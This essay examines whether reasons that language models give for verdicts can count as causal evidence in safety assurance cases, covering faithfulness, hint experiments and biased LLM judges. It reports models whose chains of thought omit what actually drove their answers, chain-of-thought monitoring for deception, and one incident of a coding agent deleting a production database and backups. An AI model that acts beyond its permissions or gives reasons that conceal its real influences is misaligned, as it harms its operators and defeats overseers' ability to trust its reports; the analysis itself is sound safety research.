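# Whether the reasons language models give for their judgements can serve as causal explanations in assurance cases

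## Assurance cases and where a model's reasons enter them

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to predict how a text continues. People now use such models to make judgements, for instance whether a scan shows a tumour or which of two answers is better, and the models usually give reasons too. We call the judgement the verdict, and any text the model gives as its reasons the rationale. Rationales are fluent and often right about the subject, and some people who must show that a critical system is safe would like to use them as evidence. Their value as evidence depends largely on whether they identify what caused the verdict or are merely good arguments for it.

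Engineers set out evidence of this sort in an assurance case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system or organisation will work as intended in a stated application and environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) traces their spread to two later events. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required operators to achieve safety but let them choose how, so they needed a way to show that they had achieved it. Then in 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and offshore operators now have to submit a safety case. Most regulated sectors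 in Britain now use safety cases.

The claims in such a case can be very strict. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe that it will show certain harmful behaviours very rarely or never, where "rarely" might mean once in a million demands. For computer-controlled machinery whose failure would be catastrophic, the usual figure is below one failure in a billion. No feasible amount of testing can establish that on its own, so the classical approach also requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. Developers lack this understanding of neural networks, because they arrive at the behaviour by experimenting with training examples and the inner workings stay opaque. A model's rationale seems to fill this gap, since it reads like a plain-language account of how the system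 reached its output.

### Claims, evidence and what joins them

An assurance case is a tree of claims and evidence. The top claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Sub-claims sit below it, and the branches end in evidence, such as test results, analyses and service records. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through a small fragment about software testing, which is put into words below.

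- Claim: the test process is sound.
- Sub-claims: the test oracle (whatever decides if the outcome of a test is correct) is sound; the test procedure is sound; the software on the test bench is the actual software.
- Warrant: nothing else threatens the soundness of the process.
- Evidence for the oracle: engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system.

A warrant is the statement that justifies a step from evidence or sub-claims to a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a side-claim. Without it, all three sub-claims could be true and the test process could still be unsound because of a fault nobody had listed. A step from evidence to a claim also needs a warrant, which is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues object that, in a published safety case for an advanced AI system, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence,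 with no argument in between. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give every such step an explicit warrant with two parts: how far to believe the conclusion if the premise holds, and how far to believe it if the premise fails. If the two are equal, the premise has no bearing on how far to believe the conclusion.

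A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if the requirements have changed a little since the previous version of the system, the oracle's validation results are still true, but they don't show how it handles the changed requirements. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a log in which the oracle passed a plainly wrong output.

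To catch the undercutting sort, Bloomfield and Rushby ask of each piece of evidence whether it discriminates between the claim and its negation. One measure they use, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, needs two numbers: *p*, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The score is their difference divided by their sum:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

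Evidence scores 0.8 if it is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way scores zero, however much of it there is, and they score the validation against the old version at zero. They seldom want numbers, since a rough "low", "medium" or "high" is enough to raise the question.

### Two notations and a stricter method

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a tree. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, influenced by Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles, the reasoning between them as "strategies" in parallelograms, and references to evidence as "solutions" in circles. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and the same applies to any other notation.

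Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) serves the same purpose with fewer kinds of element. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim we are investigating. CAE has five standard blocks for building arguments: splitting a claim into parts, carrying it over to an equivalent object, making it more precise, calculating a value in it, and attaching evidence to it.

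Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter development of these ideas. Every step should ultimately be deductive, so that the sub-claims and the warrant together guarantee the claim above them. Where this is impossible, whoever writes the case must admit the gap. They must also look for defeaters and record how each one was handled. A finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Doubts may stay in the case if someone has examined and accepted them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. If someone doubts that detection would come in time, the developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case to address it, or openly record it as a residual doubt.

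### Where a rationale enters a case

A language model can give its reasons before or after its verdict. Because each piece of text it writes depends on the text so far, the model can draw on reasons it gives first, called a chain of thought, in reaching the verdict. Reasons given afterwards cannot have influenced the verdict, although they may still correctly describe what did.

Stroud, who works at the assurance consultancy Adelard, recounts a case in which a model gave reasons after the fact. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in a single call. When asked to explain, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. Stroud quotes a post-mortem's conclusion that, in current models, the ability to state a rule is independent of the ability to follow it under pressure.

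Rationales enter assurance cases by three routes. The most direct is through a model inside the critical system that explains its own outputs. In published driving systems, for example, a model gives reasons for the path it plans for the car, and the designers present those reasons as making the system interpretable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical failure in which a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the rationale reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the rationale would then look for the wrong fault.

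A model can also work on the safety evidence from outside the system. An LLM judge, a language model that grades, compares or reviews other work, might score test outcomes, draft part of an argument or look for gaps in one. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on handling doubts in safety cases, cites a NASA report on proposals to have language models produce or assess assurance arguments. In this role, the model's rationale supports a verdict about the evidence, such as "this hazard analysis is complete", and a human reviewer may accept the verdict because the rationale reads well. Stroud asks how much confidence regulators should place in assurances that an AI generated.

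Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models use rationales differently, as evidence about the model itself. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies. The property at issue is often whether the model deceives its developers or pursues aims they did not give it, and its written reasoning is an obvious place to look for evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, but acknowledges that the text represents the model's reasoning incompletely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on sabotage by the company's own models as a series of claims, and includes reasoning faithfulness as one of its headings.

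On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic explains that when a model complies with a harmful request, investigators want to know whether it missed the harm or saw it and went ahead, because the two failures call for different safeguards. To find out, they consult the reasoning transcript "cautiously", compare nearby runs, and check how the behaviour changes when they remove parts of the set-up. This is more careful than simply quoting the transcript, but it still gives the text some weight as a report of causes.

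All three routes lack a warrant for moving from "the model wrote that it decided because of X" to "it decided because of X". Lee and colleagues list "causal/explanatory" among the types of argument that an AI safety case may contain, so a premise of this kind already has a recognised place there.

### How much research relies on the text

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how many researchers do this. They collected preprints from arXiv that were at least eight pages long and whose abstracts contained "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning", and kept the 1,000 most recent, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. OpenAI's model GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels. Papers in the lowest level make no claim about interpretability, and those in the second mention it only as framing. Papers in the third show the chain of thought to readers as an explanation but don't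 use it for anything further. Papers in the top two levels rely on that explanation, either in their methods (for example, to diagnose a model's errors) or for safety and deployment.

GPT-4o received only excerpts from each paper, up to 12,000 characters in all. These were the abstract, parts of the introduction, discussion and limitations, and the text around any sentence with words such as "explainability" or "transparency". Its instructions included a counterfactual test, which was to ask which claims in the paper would become false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation. If none would, the paper belongs in the lower levels.

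By this test, 21.7% of the papers depended on the text being faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what caused the verdict. Of all papers, 18.6% relied on this faithfulness in their methods and 3.1% relied on it for safety or deployment. Another 15.2% showed the text to readers as an explanation without building on it. The monthly figures showed no sign of a decline.

In fields where mistakes are costly the numbers are smaller and mostly the shares are higher.

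| Field | Papers that depend on faithful text | Papers in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 35 | 40% |
| Autonomous systems | 14 | 37 | 38% |
| Law and finance | 3 | 13 | 23% |

Barez and colleagues ran further automated and manual checks for these three fields. Even so, one extra paper in law and finance would shift that field's share by almost eight points, and 23% is close to the overall figure anyway. The results for medicine and autonomous systems are stronger evidence.

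The headline figure of 21.7% is probably too high. In one check, the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80 of them. GPT-4o placed ten papers in the top two levels that the human reader placed lower. If it put about 22 of the 100 there, as it did in the full sample, the human reader rejected nearly half of those placements, and the real share may be closer to one paper in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed some. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as reliance. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method, for instance as a reward signal in training, without claiming that the text explained anything. A stricter reader might say that such a method still relies on the text.

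The study itself used an LLM judge, GPT-4o, and the answer format asked for the level first and then the reasons, in sixty words or fewer. Those reasons are therefore also rationales written after the verdict. Barez and colleagues sensibly checked the verdicts against a human reader's, which does not require trusting the reasons.

The sample consists of research papers, not safety cases, and ends in June 2025, so it does not cover later practice. It does show that inferring causes from a model's text is common enough to matter, and that some authors do so in medicine and driving, where a safety case would have to defend the inference.

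### An invented example: deferring aircraft defects

In a hypothetical example, an airline uses a language model to sort maintenance reports. For each defect, the model receives the mechanic's description, the relevant page of the maintenance manual, the aircraft's recent history and the time of its next departure. The model then marks the defect "safe to defer" or "fix before flight" and gives a paragraph of reasons.

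A mechanic reports hydraulic fluid seeping from a fitting on an aircraft's left main landing gear at two drops a minute. The manual allows five. The aircraft is due to leave in fifty minutes. The model marks the defect "safe to defer" and recommends another inspection within three days. It writes that the leak is well below the limit, that the fluid level is normal and that a second hydraulic system can take over if the first fails, but it does not mention the departure time. An experienced engineer reads the paragraph and finds nothing wrong with it.

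After a year the airline has several thousand such paragraphs, and its engineers have judged nearly all of those they sampled to be technically sound. The airline is now writing a safety case for the sorting system. Its top claim is that the system does not release aircraft with defects that needed repair before flight. One sub-claim is that the model decides only on the technical condition of the defect, and the airline wants to cite the paragraphs as evidence for this.

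## Justification, causal explanation and faithfulness

The airline's paragraph about the leaking fitting bears on three questions that are easily confused. Is the verdict right that the aircraft can fly safely with this leak? What would justify deferring the repair? And what in the input led the model to write "safe to defer" rather than "fix before flight"?

Answering one of these questions need not answer the others. The verdict may be right, because the fitting holds for three days, even if the reasons for it were poor. The manual's limit, the fluid level and the second hydraulic system would justify deferral even if the model had in effect chosen at random. To learn what produced the verdict, the airline has to investigate the model. Suppose its engineers resubmit the report, changing only the departure time from fifty minutes away to the next morning, and the model now marks the defect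 "fix before flight". The short turnaround then seems to have helped produce the original verdict. The model's paragraph is wrong as an account of what produced the verdict, though it is still a good justification and is what Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls truthful, since it agrees with the facts.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about people's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action from the viewpoint of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. A manager who cites lateness when dismissing an employee, but really wants to give the job to a friend, has given a normative reason that did not motivate the dismissal.

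The airline's sub-claim, that the model decides only on the technical condition of the defect, is about what causes its verdicts. If a short turnaround biases the model towards deferral, the bias does little harm for a leak of two drops a minute. But if the next leak is close to the limit, the same bias could lead to the release of an aircraft that should have stayed on the ground, and nobody could detect that risk from a good justification of the earlier verdict.

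### What it takes for a factor to matter

Engineers need a definition of "produced" that they can test. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation provides one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C. A randomised experiment is the standard example.

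This separates causes from signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both. A falling needle is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. The airline's records could be misleading in the same way. Mechanics might mostly report small defects during short stops and serious ones during overnight checks. The records would then show more deferrals before early departures even if the schedule had no effect on the model's judgements.

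The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes *do*(*F* = *f*) when someone sets a factor *F* to the value *f*, as opposed to merely observing that it has that value. If *V* is the verdict, *F* matters to *V* when, for at least two values *f* and *f′*,

$$P(V \mid do(F=f)) \neq P(V \mid do(F=f'))$$

The formula means that setting the factor differently changes how likely each verdict is. It uses probabilities because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same report can receive different verdicts on different runs. The result of the single rerun described above could therefore have been due to chance. Suppose the airline submits the report 100 times with departure in fifty minutes and 100 times with departure the next morning, and the model defers the repair 94 times in the first case and 61 times in the second. For this defect, the short turnaround then raises the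 chance of deferral by about 33 percentage points.

Careless edits can spoil such a test. Woodward requires that the change affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. A drug trial violates this requirement when patients recover through a placebo effect rather than through the drug. If the engineers replace "departs in fifty minutes" with "overnight stop at main base", they also suggest to the model that a hangar and spare parts are available, which could itself change the verdict. Language models suit these tests unusually well in one respect, because engineers can edit one phrase and rerun the same model on otherwise identical text, whereas a human inspector would remember the first version.

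A causal relationship may also hold only over a limited range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spring, whose pull grows in proportion to the stretch until someone stretches it too far. Similarly, the departure time might affect the model's judgement of a leak of four drops a minute, near the manual's limit, but not of one or twelve. Engineers who tested only mild leaks would see no effect, but would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the schedule.

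A cause is harder to detect when it has a backup. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gunman kills someone while another stands ready to shoot if the first does not. Stopping the first gunman would not have saved the victim, but that gunman's shot caused the death. Similarly, a normal fluid level and a working second hydraulic system might each be enough for the model to defer. Varying either alone would then not change the verdict, so engineers who applied the formula to one factor at a time would dismiss both. To detect the second system's effect, they would have to set the fluid level to "low" first and then vary the second system. Geneticists use much the same method when they switch off a backup gene before testing the main one.

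### Named factors and effective factors

Once the engineers know which factors affect the verdict, they can compare them with the factors the model names. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) define two yes-or-no quantities for this comparison. They insert a word or phrase into a question and ask the model to answer and explain both versions. Influence is 1 if the insertion changes the answer, and mention is 1 if the explanation of the new answer cites the insertion. Otherwise, each is 0.

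In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked for Jordan's motive, a model chooses "to be helpful", but it chooses "to take credit" if the word "secretly" is added. Because that word changed the answer, a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

Each factor therefore falls into one of four cells. The entries below assume that the airline has tested the landing-gear report and ruled out backup causes.

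| | Named in the rationale | Not named in the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the verdict | Correct report: the leak rate | Omission: the departure time |
| Changing it leaves the verdict alone | Idle reason: the second hydraulic system | Correct silence: an old cabin-light fault |

An omission is a factor that influenced the verdict but is missing from the rationale, while an idle reason is one that the rationale gives but that had no effect on the verdict. Experimenters have found both in language models, and the two threaten different safety claims. The omission in the table defeats the claim that the model decides only on technical condition. The idle reason defeats any claim that the model takes account of the backup system, because the model would defer the same leak on an aircraft whose second hydraulic system was out of service.

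A model can pass a test that checks only for omissions by mentioning everything in the input, and one that checks only for reasons that had no influence on the answer by giving no reasons. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation, over a set of test questions, between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. The correlation is 1 if the model mentions exactly those insertions that changed its answers, and Cheah and colleagues score both strategies at zero.

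Mention is still a loose criterion. The airline's model could write that the aircraft leaves in fifty minutes but that this played no part in the decision, and a test that only looked for the departure time would count it. For the table to be relevant to causes, "named" has to mean "given as a reason for the verdict". The table also has no category for a factor that the model names correctly but describes wrongly. For example, the model might cite the leak rate and the manual's limit of five drops but in practice defer anything below seven.

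### What a faithful rationale has to get right

The definition of faithfulness in Barez and colleagues covers that case. On their account, an explanation is faithful if it names every factor that made an important difference to the decision and gets right how those factors worked together to produce it. They break this down into four conditions on a chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant.
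- Causal dependence: the conclusion really comes from the stated reasoning, and not from an ulterior motive or some other factor behind it.
- Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the conclusion.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

An explanation should include only reasons that played a part in the answer (relevance) and leave none of them out (completeness). The example given for dependence is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm, with a false hint added to the prompt that the sides sum to 32. A model may copy the 32 into its last step as the answer without mentioning the hint. The steps look like a calculation, but the answer came from the hint. The explanation is also incomplete because it omits the hint, so dependence and completeness overlap.

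Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about soundness. They write that it is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first position is better, because requiring soundness confuses what produced the verdict with what would justify it. If the airline's model deferred the leak because it misread the limit as fifty drops a minute, a faithful rationale would contain that mistake, and the engineers would want to see it.

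A faithful rationale does not have to report every computation. Barez and colleagues require only a correct causal abstraction, a simplified causal model that keeps the parts that matter. For example, Hooke's law correctly gives a spring's pull for any stretch within the law's range without describing the atoms in the metal. A large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes, and a complete record of them would be accurate but useless to a reviewer.

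Under Herrera's stricter standard, a faithful explanation avoids simplification as well as fabrication. Taken literally, this would exclude any explanation in ordinary language. Some philosophers make a related objection to interventionism itself. They argue that more detail always answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, so the most detailed explanation should always be the best. This objection has little force in an assurance case, where the claim determines which questions need answers. For the airline's claim, the rationale has to show correctly which features of the report affect the verdict, and how. It must therefore include the departure time, but it doesn't need to explain how the network represents a hydraulic leak.

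Even by this standard, faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that any explanation of a model is an approximation and so loses information. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness instead, either for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. The airline might find that the model's reasons are accurate for worn tyres but unreliable for hydraulic leaks. A safety case could then limit its claim to tyres.

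### Faithful and plausible

The same paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

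They also argue that people who judge an explanation's quality are measuring its plausibility and cannot tell whether it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. This claim is slightly too strong, since a careful reader can sometimes catch an unfaithful rationale from the text alone. Barez and colleagues describe models that miscalculate the side of a triangle and then use the correct length a few lines later without comment, so the written steps cannot be how they reached the answer. But a text without such slips may still be unfaithful. The airline's engineers, who found nearly all the sampled paragraphs technically sound, would have approved the landing-gear paragraph whether or not the departure time had affected the verdict.

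Evidence that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them also does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Likewise, the airline's reviewers might catch more bad deferrals by reading the paragraphs without learning that the schedule matters.

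A test of faithfulness must be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this requirement and describes earlier research in which some methods for explaining a neural network gave the same output after researchers replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones. Those methods were therefore not describing what the network had learned.

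### Two senses of "post hoc"

When people call a rationale post hoc, they may mean only that the model wrote it after the verdict, or they may mean that it justifies the verdict without reporting what produced it. The second sense is more useful because a rationale can have either property without the other.

A chain of thought comes before the verdict, but something else may have influenced both. In the triangle example, the hint determines both the working and the answer that follows it. If the airline's model had written its paragraph before its verdict, the approaching departure could have led it to focus on the second hydraulic system and omit a leak at the same fitting last month. Each sentence might then have influenced the verdict, but a reader would still not know why the model had chosen those sentences.

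Text that a model writes after its verdict can be accurate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the model has no direct access to it. At a low setting, Gemini described how high and low temperatures affect text, judged its own recent responses to be consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that its temperature was relatively low. At a high setting, the same prompt produced a garbled denial that it had such a parameter. The model's reports are therefore not dependable, and a lucky guess of "low" would look the same as a correct inference. But the example shows how an accurate report is possible, since the temperature affects the text and the model can infer the temperature from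 it.

Comșa and Shanahan contrast the temperature report with Gemini's response when asked to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. It was most likely imitating the way human writers talk about their work. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. Both reports came after the fact, but only the temperature report meets this condition.

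### Whether a model can explain itself

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that self-explanations never meet such a condition. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and generates the explanation word by word, like any other output. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters, or the activations, which are the values computed inside the network as it produced the original output. If the model has no access to these while it writes, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it does not give the model access to its own workings.

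Self-explanations are therefore outputs like any other, and Sarkar proposes calling them "exoplanations" because they are external to what they seem to explain. In one of the paper's examples, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case ChatGPT had invented was real, and it replied that it was.

Sarkar is right that a self-explanation deserves no special authority, but like any other output, it may still carry information about its cause. A barometer reading is informative about air pressure because air pressure moves the needle, and the reading can help predict a storm without causing it. Similarly, a rationale can be informative about a verdict without having influenced it if the same factors reliably affect both, and only experiments can show whether they do.

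The argument also depends on whether its "if" clause is true. In a standard language model, intermediate results from processing the question and the verdict remain available while the model writes its explanation, so the model can draw on some of what drove the verdict, though it may not do so. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, notes that an explanation that omits a known cause fits two accounts equally well. The cause may have played no part in the writing of the explanation, or it may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Collecting more transcripts cannot show which account is correct.

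Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside four models for signs that the explanation reuses what drove the answer. In three of them, every promising result failed a comparison with a matched control. The fourth passed on one measure, but the interventions compared were of unequal size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that access is "not established", a much weaker claim than Sarkar's "cannot".

There is some evidence that models can report what drove their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, so that some attributes of the options counted much more than others. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how much each attribute had counted. The reports correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For models without the training,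 the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people prefer does not explain the result.

However, the training may have stored the weights as facts about the model, which it then recalled without observing its own decisions. Such facts could still help an assurance case if they were accurate, but they would reveal little about a passing influence, such as an odd phrase in one mechanic's report. A correlation of about 0.5 also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights, which is much too weak for a safety claim.

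Developers may be able to improve on this. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two models for mentioning an inserted phrase exactly when it had changed the answer. The correlation between the phrase's influence and its mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can also learn to describe their internal mechanisms. It is therefore too sweeping to say that language models in general cannot report what caused their judgements, but a developer who relies on a particular model's rationales has to show that they do so.

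### Prediction, rationale and explanation

The evidence a developer needs depends on what the developer claims. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) discusses the use of language models to explain why people decide as they do, and orders three claims by the evidence they need.

Decision prediction is the least demanding of the three claims, and the evidence for it is that a model correctly forecasts choices it has not seen. Rationale generation requires coherent and psychologically informed reasons, and the evidence for it is that readers or experts find those reasons plausible. Decision explanation requires an account that tracks what generated or shaped the decision. To support this claim, researchers must state what they mean to explain, such as a person's attention or aversion to loss, and show that their results rule out weaker alternatives. For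 example, one system might forecast the choice while another writes convincing reasons for it. Together, they could do well on both prediction and plausibility without explaining the decision.

A model's rationale for a human decision may be faithful to the model's own computation and still be wrong about the person. This additional gap disappears when a model gives reasons for its own verdict, and researchers can also rerun the decision as often as they like. Otherwise, Wang's ladder still applies. So far, the airline has evidence of rationale generation, since its engineers have found the paragraphs technically sound.

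It could easily build the narrator, too. A second model would receive only the mechanic's report and the verdict, and write a paragraph of reasons. If the engineers rated these paragraphs as highly as the originals, their ratings could not show that the originals report causes, because the second model took no part in the decisions and did not have the departure time.

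## Whether the reasons leave out what moved the verdict

A reader cannot tell that a rationale omits a cause without already knowing the cause. Experimenters therefore supply the cause themselves. They add an irrelevant detail, called a planted influence, to the input, see whether the verdict changes, and then check whether the rationale mentions it.

### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 498 multiple-choice exam questions in four steps:

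1. The model answers a question, and the experimenter records the answer and the chain of thought.
2. The model answers the same question again with a hint added. The hint favours one particular wrong answer, for example by stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The hint counts as an influence only if the model's answer has changed, and changed to C.
4. For those cases alone, a reader checks whether the chain of thought gives the hint as something the answer depends on. Young's main reader was another language model.

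The result is a mention rate:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{moved verdicts whose rationale mentions the detail}}{\text{all moved verdicts}}$$

The denominator matters because a model that ignored the professor is right not to mention the professor. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which tests medical reasoning with seven kinds of misleading hint, divides by all hinted questions instead. On this measure, a model that never followed a hint would score zero for faithfulness.

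Even with the right denominator, a few cases may be false positives, because a wavering model might switch to C by chance.

### The first results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

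In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lack of space does not explain the omissions, because the chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, as Young notes.

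### LLM judges and the labels they leave out

LLM judges compare pieces of work whose merits are open to argument. This is closer to reviewing safety evidence than answering exam questions, which have correct answers that a reader can look up. Two studies from Sharif University of Technology deliberately introduced influences on such judges.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. For each pair, the model had to choose the better item and briefly explain why it was better. Labels placed after the two items described one as "written recently (in 2025)" and dated the other to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

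GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 factual pairs when that answer was labelled 2025, and in 42 when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. At least 30 verdicts must have depended on the label. The number could be higher, because verdicts that moved towards the older label would cancel some of those that moved towards the newer one. None of the rationales mentioned the date. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

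Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. They again used 100 pairs from each collection and tried six families of label: date, source, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some of their results for the date labels are below.

| Judge | Material | Shift towards the 2025 label (points) | Rationales that mention the date |
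|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 16 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | 29 | 5% |

GPT-4o's date results are the same in both papers, so they probably come from the same runs and should count once.

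Gemma and Qwen were the exceptions. Their rationales for judgements of factual answers often mentioned the date, but it affected their verdicts about as much as it affected those of GPT-4o and Llama. Mentioning an influence evidently does not remove it, although it does let a reader see the problem. When the same two models judged stories, the date affected their verdicts nearly as much, but their rationales almost never mentioned it. An auditor who found the date in over half of Qwen's rationales for factual answers would have been badly wrong to expect the same for stories.

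Other labels had similar effects. On stories, the label "educated" shifted Qwen's choices by 74 points, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. All six judges tended to favour work by older authors, but none of their rationales on stories mentioned age. GPT-4o preferred factual answers labelled "expert" to those labelled "unknown source" by 18 points, also without mentioning the label.

Swapping the gender labels "male" and "female" shifted the choices by no more than about six points in either direction, and no rationale mentioned gender. That omission seems correct, and the small shifts indicate how much verdicts vary when a label has no real effect. Shifts of 30 or 70 points are far larger. Ethnicity labels barely changed Qwen's verdicts on factual answers, but 46% of its rationales mentioned them. So whether a rationale mentions a label is not a reliable sign of whether the label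 affected the verdict.

#### How much the judge studies establish

The output format put the verdict before the reason. The label was still in the model's context when it wrote the reason, so this order does not excuse the omission. But the result covers only judges that give the verdict first. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might mention the label more often.

Marioriyad and colleagues also averaged mentions over all verdicts, not only those that moved. This does not affect the zeros, because if no rationale mentions the date, no rationale for a moved verdict does. Gemma's 46% is harder to interpret. It is 92 of 200 rationales, and a net shift of 37 points means that the label affected at least 37 pairs, or 74 verdicts. Those 92 rationales could include the ones for all of the affected verdicts or for almost none of them.

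A date may also be relevant to a factual answer. An explanation of genetics from 1950 probably contains mistakes, so a judge could reasonably mark it down for its age. But if the date changed the verdict, the rationale should mention it, whether or not it was a good reason. The date is harder to defend as a reason for judging stories, and Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points came from stories.

The wording of the request matters more, because "a brief explanation of why this response is better" is a request for a justification. A judge that answers it literally will write about the response's merits, whatever drove its choice. The experiments therefore show that the ordinary rationales people collect from LLM judges are not also reports of what caused the verdicts, but not that the same judges would leave out the label if asked what had influenced them.

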